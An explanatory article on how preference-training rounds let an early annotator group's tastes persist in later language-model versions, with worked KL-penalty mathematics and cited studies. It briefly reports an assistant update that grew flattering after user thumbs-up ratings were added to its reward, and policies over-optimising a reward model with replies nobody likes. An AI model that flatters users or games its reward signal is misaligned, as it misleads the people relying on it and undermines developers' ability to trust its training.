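# Inherited group bias in continual preference alignment

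## How preference training proceeds in rounds

In preference alignment, developers train a language model to give replies that people prefer. In continual alignment, they repeat this training as new feedback arrives, starting each round from the models the previous round produced. If the earliest feedback came mostly from one group of people, the language model may keep favouring that group's preferences even after most of the feedback comes from others. The extent of this inherited group bias depends on what each round takes over from the one before.

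The first group can be small. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and worked almost entirely with English instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money the team had most comparisons judged by a single contractor each. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the finished model about as much as those who had produced it. That is mildly reassuring, but the team called the test preliminary and left open how the model would do with broader groups of users.

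Suppose a company starts with an assistant of this kind, later offers it in Brazil, Egypt and Japan, and trains it on new feedback from users there. A user asks for help turning down an invitation. The assistant can write a short, direct refusal or a longer one that opens with an apology. The contractors mostly chose the direct version, but the new users mostly choose the apology. The contractors are the source group, the people whose preferences shaped the starting models (the models that the sequence of updates begins with), and the new users are the later group.

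### A single round

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text and is better at continuing a prompt than at answering it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to give those replies a high probability. InstructGPT used only about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The result is a policy, meaning a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over replies y to a prompt x. This policy already reflects the taste of the contractors who wrote many of the example replies.

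Next come comparisons. The developer samples two replies from the policy and asks an annotator which is better, a judgement that people often find easier to give than a well-written reply of their own. From many such judgements the developer trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that reply a beats reply b to the logistic function of their difference in reward:

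P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it.

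The formula has no term for who is judging. If 70% of the contractors choose the direct refusal, the best fit scores it 0.85 points higher than the other response. If only 30% of the new users choose it and the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from both groups, the best fit gives the two responses equal scores, although each group has a clear preference.

The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

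maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over replies that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how strongly a given divergence is penalised. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those in its training data. A policy whose replies are very different from those can score highly with replies that nobody likes, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the replies varied. But it applies to every departure from the reference policy alike, including one that new users would welcome.

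The training commonly uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them and the algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the optimum of the penalised objective ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a reply equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). That leftover term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the comparisons. For a chosen reply a and a rejected reply b, the loss is:

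−log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)) )

At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability for every comparison is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly where the implied ranking is wrong. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. For continual alignment, the main difference is that DPO produces no reward model to pass to the next round, though it still needs a reference policy.

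### From one round to the next

A round is one cycle of collecting preferences, updating the reward model (if there is one) and updating the policy. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the cycle indefinitely, gathering new comparisons on the best current policy each time. One reason to repeat it is that an improving policy produces replies unlike those the reward model has seen, and fresh comparisons bring the reward model up to date. Another is that what counts as a good answer changes. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policies and public opinion changed from stage to stage and an assistant's answers had to change with them.

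In the continual version, training for the policy of round t, πₜ, starts from the weights of the previous round's policy, πₜ₋₁, and π₀ is the SFT model. Zhang and colleagues also carry over the reward model's weights from the previous round and train it further on the new comparisons. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same chain of policies and also makes πₜ₋₁ the reference policy for round t, so the penalty pulls πₜ back towards the policy it started from. In the running example, the company would continue training the policy and reward model from the contractors' round on comparisons from Brazil, Egypt and Japan.

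The most obvious reason to train in rounds is that retraining on all the data at each update takes a great deal of time and computing. Privacy rules may also bar a developer from keeping users' old conversations, and sometimes the developer never had the old data. For example, someone who downloads an open model such as Vicuna and adapts it to a specialized field such as video games gets the weights but not the comparisons used to train them.

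The alternative is iterated RLHF, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes as Anthropic practised it. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team had crowdworkers compare responses from its best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. It trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the same one. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained on a mixture of early and late comparisons to one trained only on early comparisons.

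After retraining, earlier rounds still influence the new models through the data, though no longer through the weights. The helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's project consisted of 44,000 from the initial model, 52,000 from a stage in which an early reward model picked the best of several replies, and 22,000 from the weekly updates, so the newest made up less than a fifth. At one point, roughly 20 crowdworkers from a US-based pool accounted for about 80% of the data. If the later group in the running example supplied a fifth of the pooled comparisons, the direct refusal would win 62% of the pool, and a reward model trained from scratch would still score it about half a point higher than the alternative. That lead would come from the mixture of data, not from the starting models.

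Many designs fall between full retraining and strict continual training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists three choices that a developer makes in each round. The reward model can train on the latest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from every round. The policy can optimise against the latest reward model or a combination of all reward models so far. Policy training can start from the SFT model, from the last round's policy, or from a point between that policy's initial and final weights.

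Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a small policy (410 million parameters), using a much larger reward model in place of annotators. Pooling all comparisons gave by far the best results. Restarting from the SFT model was robust, while policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, the reward model's preferences stayed the same in all four rounds, so the experiment provides evidence on how long mistakes persist but does not test what happens when annotators change.

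A characteristic failure of continual training is catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. In the CPPO experiments, a reward model for summaries ranked 74.4% of test pairs correctly on posts about relationships, but only 69.7% after further training on posts about other subjects. Researchers describe a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a model has learned, and plasticity, which is its capacity to learn something new.

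Two common remedies favour stability. A retention penalty is a term added to the training objective that discourages changes to what the model learned in earlier rounds. It may act on the weights or on the probabilities of replies. With a penalty on the weights, the reward model for summaries kept 72.0% accuracy on the relationship posts, and its accuracy on the new subjects was 74.8%, against 75.0% without the penalty. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into later training, so it is possible only if the developer has been able to keep some. CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign, three methods designed for continual alignment, build on these ideas.

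Researchers measure the effect of later training on earlier tasks with backward transfer. This is a model's performance on an earlier task after the final round minus its performance just after learning that task, averaged over all earlier tasks. A negative figure means forgetting, and a positive one means that later rounds helped. If the contractors' preferences count as the earlier task, an assistant that learns to apologise to everybody will show negative backward transfer, even if the new users like the change. Chen and colleagues consider continual alignment the least studied part of continual learning for language models, and observe that most methods deal with forgetting and few with conflicts between preferences held at the same time.

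### How developers update deployed models

The training described in published accounts of large assistants resembles iterated RLHF more than strict continual alignment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, in which OpenAI takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This process need not use the previous assistant's weights, but the new model can still pick up that assistant's habits because "existing models" write some of the ideal responses.

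The same account shows that the weighting of feedback matters. The update of April 25, 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI has continued to use feedback from users. Its 2026 release notes list a February update to the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses and describe the later GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback.

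Meta gives a fuller description in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the team gathers recent conversations and annotations, trains Bradley-Terry reward models, and then trains the chat model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Both the chat model and the reward models start from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B rather than from the previous generation.

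Older preferences still enter through the training mixture, which includes data from Llama 3.1's own alignment and high-scoring replies that a pool of candidate models gave to users' prompts. Nie and colleagues monitor the mix of regions and languages when they sample conversations. But the reward signal comes mainly from trained annotators and secondarily from predictions of users' behaviour, so a wider range of users changes the prompts more directly than it changes the judgements.

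Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its Composer model much more often. It trains the model on signals from live interactions with users and produces a new checkpoint about every five hours. A developer could hardly repeat all of a model's post-training that often, so each checkpoint presumably continues from a recent one. That would make Composer the closest of these products to continual alignment in the strict sense.

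## What counts as inherited group bias

If the company finds that its assistant still pleases the contractors more than the new users after several rounds of feedback from Brazil, Egypt and Japan, the gap alone doesn't show where it came from. It could come from the contractors' preferences passed on through the starting models, from the later comparisons, or from a flaw in the reward model. To find out, the company would have to rerun the whole sequence with starting models trained on another group's preferences and everything afterwards unchanged. Inherited group bias is the resulting change in the gap.

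### The definition

Let U_G(π) be group G's satisfaction with a policy π. One possible measure is how often members of the group prefer the policy's replies to a fixed set of alternatives. For a source group S and a later group L, the gap in satisfaction is:

gap(π) = U_S(π) − U_L(π)

Now let π_T(S) be the policy after the last round, T, when S's preferences shaped the starting models, and let π_T(R) be the policy after the same rounds when a replacement group, R, shaped them instead. The inherited group bias B is:

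B = E[gap(π_T(S))] − E[gap(π_T(R))]

E is the average over repeated training runs, because chance makes each run end in a slightly different policy. Both terms measure the gap between S and L. They differ only in the group behind the starting models, while the pretrained model, the later comparisons and the training settings stay the same. R must also supply as much data as S, of similar quality, or B would partly measure the effect of better data.

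Suppose the assistant that started from the contractors' preferences satisfies them 75% of the time and the new users 60% of the time, a gap of 15 points. If the company starts from the new users' preferences instead, the same later training gives 66% and 68%, a gap of −2. B is then 17 points, made up of the 9 points that contractors gain when training starts from their preferences and the 8 that new users lose. The two parts are worth reporting separately because a start that helps one group without hurting the other is a lesser problem. B compares each group's ratings of one assistant only with that group's ratings of the other, so it stays the same if Japanese users rate everything lower by a constant amount.

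The inherited bias B can differ from the visible gap. The gap can be zero because later data happen to offset the bias, and it can be wide even when B is zero. B also depends on the replacement group R. It would probably be smaller if R were an even mix of contractors and new users, so a figure for B means little unless the replacement group is named.

In practice each policy writes the replies that users compare, so a different start would also change the later feedback. Fixing the later comparisons leaves out this effect, and measuring it would take a separate experiment in which the company fixes the users and prompts but lets each policy write its own replies.

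Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, made the same kind of comparison with image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a large dataset, trained one source model on the altered photographs and another on clean ones, and adapted both to new tasks whose training images had no squares. Classifiers that began from the altered model were more likely to make mistakes when the team added a square to a test image. When the team retrained only the last layer, the effect persisted even if the new training images had squares spread evenly over all classes. Retraining every layer on those balanced images removed it. Salman and colleagues explain the persistence using a linear classifier, in which training changes the weights only in directions that the new examples cover, so a dependence on a feature missing from those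 examples remains. The experiment gives no estimate for language models, but it suggests that preferences that later feedback doesn't address are the most likely to last.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes training separate language models for 13 demographic groups from one shared base. In each training pair, the chosen reply states the group's most common answer to a survey question and the rejected reply states a different one. The training uses 30 pairs per question for each group and excludes questions on which all the groups being compared share the same top answer. Measuring B would also require putting such models through identical later rounds. No continual alignment study seems to have done this, so B apparently remains unmeasured.

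### Five similar faults

If 80% of the comparisons in a later round come from Brazil and 20% from Japan, and users in the two countries disagree about apologies, a single reward model will mostly fit the Brazilian preferences. The Japanese preferences would be outweighed whichever group had come first, so the Japanese users' dissatisfaction adds nothing to B. The term preference collapse is used by Zhang and colleagues, who developed COPR, for an extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no effect on training. This can happen in a single round, with no earlier group involved.

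Unrepresentative later data can be harder to recognise because it may also favour the source group. The company might pay its original contractors to judge most of the later comparisons too. The assistant would then suit the contractors even if it had started from the new users' preferences. The company would need to recruit different annotators, because replacing the starting models would achieve little.

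Inherited bias differs from forgetting because it requires some earlier learning to survive. If later training makes the assistant worse at arithmetic for everyone, it has forgotten something, but the gap between groups hasn't changed. The two can still occur together in one model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were trained with DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, the margin by which they favoured the better reply fell on average across the helpfulness pairs but rose on 39.3% of them. An assistant could likewise lose the contractors' taste for direct refusals and keep their taste for first names, while the average over all their preferences barely changed.

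People's preferences also change. Perhaps the contractors and the new users both once liked replies to begin with cheerful small talk but have since tired of it. An assistant that still begins this way is out of date, but it would be equally out of date if the new users had shaped the starting models, so B is zero. This comparison requires the company to judge both final policies by people's current preferences.

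Real change is easy to confuse with noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied for no clear reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where annotators gave different scores to identical chatbot exchanges. In 57% of them, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference, and only one case looked like a genuine preference still forming. Such random reversals make B harder to estimate but don't push it in either direction, so more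 raters and repeated questions will help.

The last of the five is a quirk of the reward model, such as scoring long replies too highly. Longer answers tend to look more helpful, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this verbosity bias among the common errors in preference data. If comparisons from any group would produce the same quirk, replacing the contractors changes nothing and B is zero. B is still zero if long replies are harder on people reading in a second language, because the quirk hurts them from either starting point. But if the contractors like detail and the new users don't, the long replies count as inherited group bias. Swapping the group can distinguish these cases. The reward model's scores alone may not, because preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains.

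### Do starting models reflect particular groups?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when individual tastes don't average out over thousands of comparisons. Independent errors centred on a stable preference shrink as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels the developer collects. They study annotators who work under strain, and their account of those annotators is still a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to a taste that a whole group shares.

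*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) provides the most direct measurements, comparing the opinions implied by seven open reward models with those of demographic groups. One dataset, OpinionQA, has the answers that Americans in 60 groups gave to 493 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then turned the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. For each question, Elle divided the distance between the model's and a group's answer distributions by the largest possible distance, then subtracted the result from 1. The model's alignment with the group is the average of these values over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

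Overall alignment with people depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people who had talked with chatbots, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The order of the groups was more consistent across models. When Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by alignment with each model, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). A Friedman test found evidence that some groups ranked consistently higher than others (statistic 295.7, p < 0.001). Models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely helped, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt.

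The ranking deserves more weight than the absolute figures, which depend partly on how widely a model spaces its scores. Elle also prefers the ranking, but because preference training, in Elle's view, uses only the relative order of replies. That claim is too strong for training with a KL penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that doubling every reward in such training has the same effect as halving β.

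These results show that a reward model can align more closely with some groups than with others before a later round begins, but they don't show that its annotators caused this. Elle did most of the work in 2024 on models that are now old, and did not train policies on them. The seven models learned from different preference data yet ranked the groups similarly, possibly because of something they had in common, such as pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports that possibility. The best-matched group also doesn't look like a typical annotator pool. Earlier research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A bias from pretraining would be present whichever group supplied the preferences, so it wouldn't count towards B unless it changed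 how strongly each group's preferences affected the model.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the data behind their continual method, COPR. They state that the preference data come from specific groups, such as native English speakers, and that the values in them may not apply to everyone. This statement is not a measurement of the bias, but it affects how to read their results. Their main benchmark moves from answering questions to summarising Reddit posts and then to continuing film reviews, without deliberately changing the group whose preferences are used. A good score therefore shows that COPR retains earlier preferences, but not whose they are or whether a different group would welcome them.

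### Hard cases

If doctors shaped the starting models of a health assistant and patients supply the later feedback, a lasting advantage for the doctors' preferences is inherited group bias by the definition. Whether it is bad depends on which preferences last. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests measuring B separately for accuracy and for clarity, since patients would presumably want the doctors' standards of accuracy to last but not their jargon.

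Doctors in different countries also disagree about how models should answer. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey on whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the reader's culture. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States chose adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. "Medical experts" is therefore too broad a name for a source group, because replacing American doctors with German ones might change the final model even if both had equally sound medical knowledge.

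Safety preferences raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the contractors always rejected replies that explained how to build a bomb, and some later users reward such replies. If the refusals persist because of the starting models, they contribute to B, even though the company wants them. The company could calculate B separately for prompts about serious harm, so that these refusals aren't mistaken for a fault. It would need to define that category carefully, because contractors may also have marked frank advice about contraception as unsafe, and many later users would see that judgment as a local custom.

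When two groups differ only in style, as they do when refusing invitations, the definition still applies, but the choice of test prompts can hide almost all of the bias. If style matters on a tenth of the prompts and B is 17 points on those, the average over all prompts is only 1.7 points. Leaving out questions on which the groups agree, as *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* does in its training data, avoids this dilution. The company should then say that the figure applies only to prompts on which the groups disagree.

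Often nobody has recorded who the annotators were. The company can still treat everyone who judged the original comparisons as the source group and estimate U_S from some of their comparisons that were kept out of training. Demographic labels might add less than one would expect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people's observed judgements are stronger evidence of their preferences than their identities are, partly because members of a nominal group vary. If the records show which judgements came from the same person, the company can group annotators who tend to choose alike. It should find the groups in one part of the data and measure the gap between them in another, because groups picked for their disagreements will seem further apart in the data used to pick them than they really are. Without such records, the company cannot see differences within the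 original pool and can use B only to compare the whole pool with another group.

### When persistence is a fault

Knowing B isn't enough for the company to decide whether to reduce it. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues call continual alignment a "continual arbitration problem", in which developers must decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. They ask how much new preferences should count against old ones, whether safety constraints should override local preferences, and whether one averaged preference model can serve cultures that disagree. In continual pretraining, developers usually treat what a model learned earlier as factual memory, but in alignment an earlier preference may be a norm that later users have good reason to reject.

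One view is that persistence is a fault unless someone can justify it. The contractors gained their influence because the company hired them first, which gives them no special claim over how a person in Japan declines an invitation. The problem may not correct itself. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may reinforce early biases as they move toward internal consistency, because a bias that fits the rest of a model's output creates no conflict to prompt a correction.

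Some developers already act on this view. In *Thomson*, a Thomson Reuters report on adapting open models, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) treat control over a model's values as part of owning the model. They describe Snowdon, a family of Qwen models that a joint laboratory with Imperial College London realigned to different values. The small version scores 91.5 on a test of political neutrality, compared with 78.5 for the original Qwen model, and the two have the same overall benchmark average. Inherited values can evidently change considerably without a general loss of ability. However, the replacement values also have a source, the institution that chose them.

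The opposing view is that arriving later gives a group no better claim than arriving first. The contractors, or people like them, may still use the assistant and rely on how it behaves. Early preferences can also contain expertise or protections that a large new group would override. Keswani and colleagues similarly ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither when a single person's moral preferences change. They think the answer depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary. For norms that should hold regardless of the latest feedback, *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* proposes inviolable constraints, such as a rule against causing harm, together with feedback from culturally diverse sources.

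The two views conflict less when the company considers one preference at a time. It can defend refusing to explain bomb-making to users in Egypt without mentioning who trained the first model, but it can't defend the blunt way of turning down an invitation like that. When there is a good reason for a preference, it is better to write it down as a rule than to leave it in the weights of an old model, because later groups can read the rule and object to it. Advice about contraception is harder, since reasons that satisfy the source group may not satisfy the later one, and someone will have to decide between them.

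Existing tests offer little help with that decision. Chen and colleagues found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment that includes conflicts between norms. Backward transfer, for example, falls both when the assistant gives up the contractors' blunt refusals and when it gives up their objection to bomb-making.

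## How the starting policy carries over

The company's assistant could keep favouring the contractors' preferences even if a later reward model measured the new users' preferences perfectly. Training also uses a KL penalty, which discourages the assistant from moving far from a reference policy, and the contractors shaped the first reference policy.

### The optimum of one round

For a single prompt, the developer is looking for the probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise:

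Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Attach a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, differentiate with respect to the probability of one reply, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging makes log π(y) equal to log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every reply. The optimal policy is therefore:

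π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all replies to the prompt. It disappears when one reply's probability is divided by another's. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is:

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

The reference policy's preference and the new users' preference add together, and β sets how much a point of reward counts. Suppose the reference policy gives nine direct refusals for every apology, and 70% of the new users prefer the apology. A well-fitted reward model scores the apology 0.85 points higher. With β = 1, the odds of a direct refusal fall from 9:1 to 3.9:1, so the assistant is still direct 79% of the time. With β = 0.1, it apologises 99.8% of the time. A β of about 0.28 would match the users' 70%, but only for this prompt and these starting odds.

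If two replies earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative odds don't change. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) extends this to whole sets of replies. Among replies with equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the proportions of the reference policy. Anything the new users' feedback doesn't score, such as the use of first names, therefore stays as the contractors left it.

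The range of the rewards also limits how much one round can change the policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if all rewards lie between 0 and R, no reply's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β). For R = 1, that factor is 2.7 when the penalty β is 1 but 485 million when β is 0.05, so the limit matters only when the penalty is strong.

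### Over several rounds

In COPR, Zhang and colleagues make each round's policy the reference for the next. Substituting one round's optimum into the next then gives a sum over rounds:

log(π_T(a) / π_T(b)) = log(π₀(a) / π₀(b)) + Σₜ (rₜ(a) − rₜ(b)) / β

The starting log-odds appear in full no matter how many rounds follow. If the reference instead stays fixed at π₀, each round's optimum depends only on π₀ and the latest reward, so the sum reduces to its last term.

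If the new users are evenly split between the two replies, a well-fitted reward model gives both the same score. The contractors' odds of 9 to 1 then stay the same through any number of rounds, with either kind of reference, so the users get nine direct refusals for every apology even though as a whole they have no preference.

Suppose each round's reward is β higher for the apology. One round then divides the odds by e, or about 2.72. If the reference is updated every round, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3.3:1, then 1.2:1, then 0.45:1. If the reference is fixed, they fall to 3.3:1 in the first round and stay there, because every later round starts again from 9:1.

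The company can isolate the starting policy's effect by repeating the calculation for a policy that began with the new users' preferences, at 1 to 9. The table gives the share of direct refusals in each case.

| Rounds completed | Updated reference, contractors' start | Updated reference, new users' start | Fixed reference, contractors' start | Fixed reference, new users' start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
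| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 76.8% | 3.9% | 76.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 1.5% | 76.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 76.8% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 76.8% | 3.9% |

With a fixed reference, the choice of starting group makes a permanent difference of 73 percentage points. With an updated reference, the difference falls from 80 points to 30 after three rounds and 2 after six. The difference in log-odds stays constant, with the odds of a direct refusal always 81 times as high when the contractors are the starting group. The gap in percentage points shrinks only because both policies are approaching the point where they always apologise.

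Updating the reference after each round can remove an inherited bias, but it can also override the preferences of many users. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of β for the apology means that only 52.5% of users prefer it. Six rounds of such feedback would make the assistant apologise 98% of the time, although almost half its users would prefer that it didn't. In general, T rounds with the same reward and an updated reference have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by T.

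These figures assume that every round reaches its optimum, that the policy can represent any distribution over replies, that β stays the same, and that each round's rewards reflect only the new users' comparisons. The last assumption fails if the reward model also starts training from the previous round's weights.

The first two are doubtful as well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and a model can't represent the optimum, training tends to collapse onto a narrow range of high-scoring replies instead of approaching the optimum. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing expected reward itself narrows a policy onto a few of several equally good outcomes, and the KL penalty only works against this.

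The contractors' reply would probably be the one that remains. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per reply, the gradient for each reply is its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average, so the more common of two equally good replies gains faster. The penalty does little to preserve the rarer one. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it penalises producing replies that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not dropping replies that the reference policy would give. Starting from 9 to 1, never apologising incurs a penalty of 0.105β and always apologising a penalty of 2.3β, about 22 times as much. Real training could therefore leave the direct refusal further ahead than the formula predicts.

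### Changing the penalty

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the influence of the reference policy as a bias in the algorithm itself, because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. For two replies and β = 1, they express the trained policy's preference for one of them as:

p_new = p_ref · p_reward / (p_ref · p_reward + (1 − p_ref)(1 − p_reward))

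Here p_ref is the reference policy's preference for that reply and p_reward is the reward model's. When people disagree, p_new equals p_reward only if the reference policy is evenly split. If p_ref is 0 or 1, the reward has no effect. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for this extreme case. They considered an unaligned reference model, but the formula is the same when the reference model's preferences come from an earlier group of users.

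Xiao and colleagues also looked for such extremes in practice. When they generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy's preference between the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that reply length explains much of this pattern. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long reply is nearly always far less probable than a short one. If length is the main cause, we can infer little from the pattern about which content the reference policy favors.

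They suggest that stopping training early can reduce the bias, though not remove it. In the running example, stopping early could easily increase the bias, because the policy starts at the contractors' 9 to 1 ratio and a shorter run leaves it closer to that ratio. Stopping early would help only where a small β would otherwise lead the policy to exaggerate the new majority.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure doesn't remove the bias either. Xiao and colleagues consider the f-divergences, a family that averages a convex function of π/π_ref over the reference policy's replies. The optimum is still π_ref multiplied by a function of the reward, so equal rewards still leave the odds unchanged. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works through one member of the family, the forward KL divergence, which reverses the roles of the two policies. Its optimum is:

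π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

The number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If users are evenly split, the odds are again 9 to 1. If the reward favours the apology by β, the odds fall to 2.2 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 under the usual penalty. The choice of divergence changes how strongly the new reward acts, but the starting odds remain a factor in the result.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy, preference matching. It takes the reference policy out of the objective and adds a term that favours variety:

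maximise E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The optimal probability of each reply is then exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all replies, which does not depend on π_ref. If users were evenly split between direct refusals and apologies, the policy would give each half the time, and if 70% preferred the apology, it would apologize 70% of the time. The team derived the term by asking which penalties make a policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. That condition gives a differential equation whose solutions all have this form, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

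Without a reference policy, however, little keeps the model writing sensible text. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful replies, and a reward model may not score such strings reliably. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own text, was 2,344 under preference matching and about 7 under the KL penalty. Some of Llama-2-7B's replies were one word repeated over and over.

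The team therefore built a conditional version that uses the variety term for text whose probability under the reference policy is at least α, and the ordinary KL penalty for all other text. The divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The average length of Llama's replies also rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

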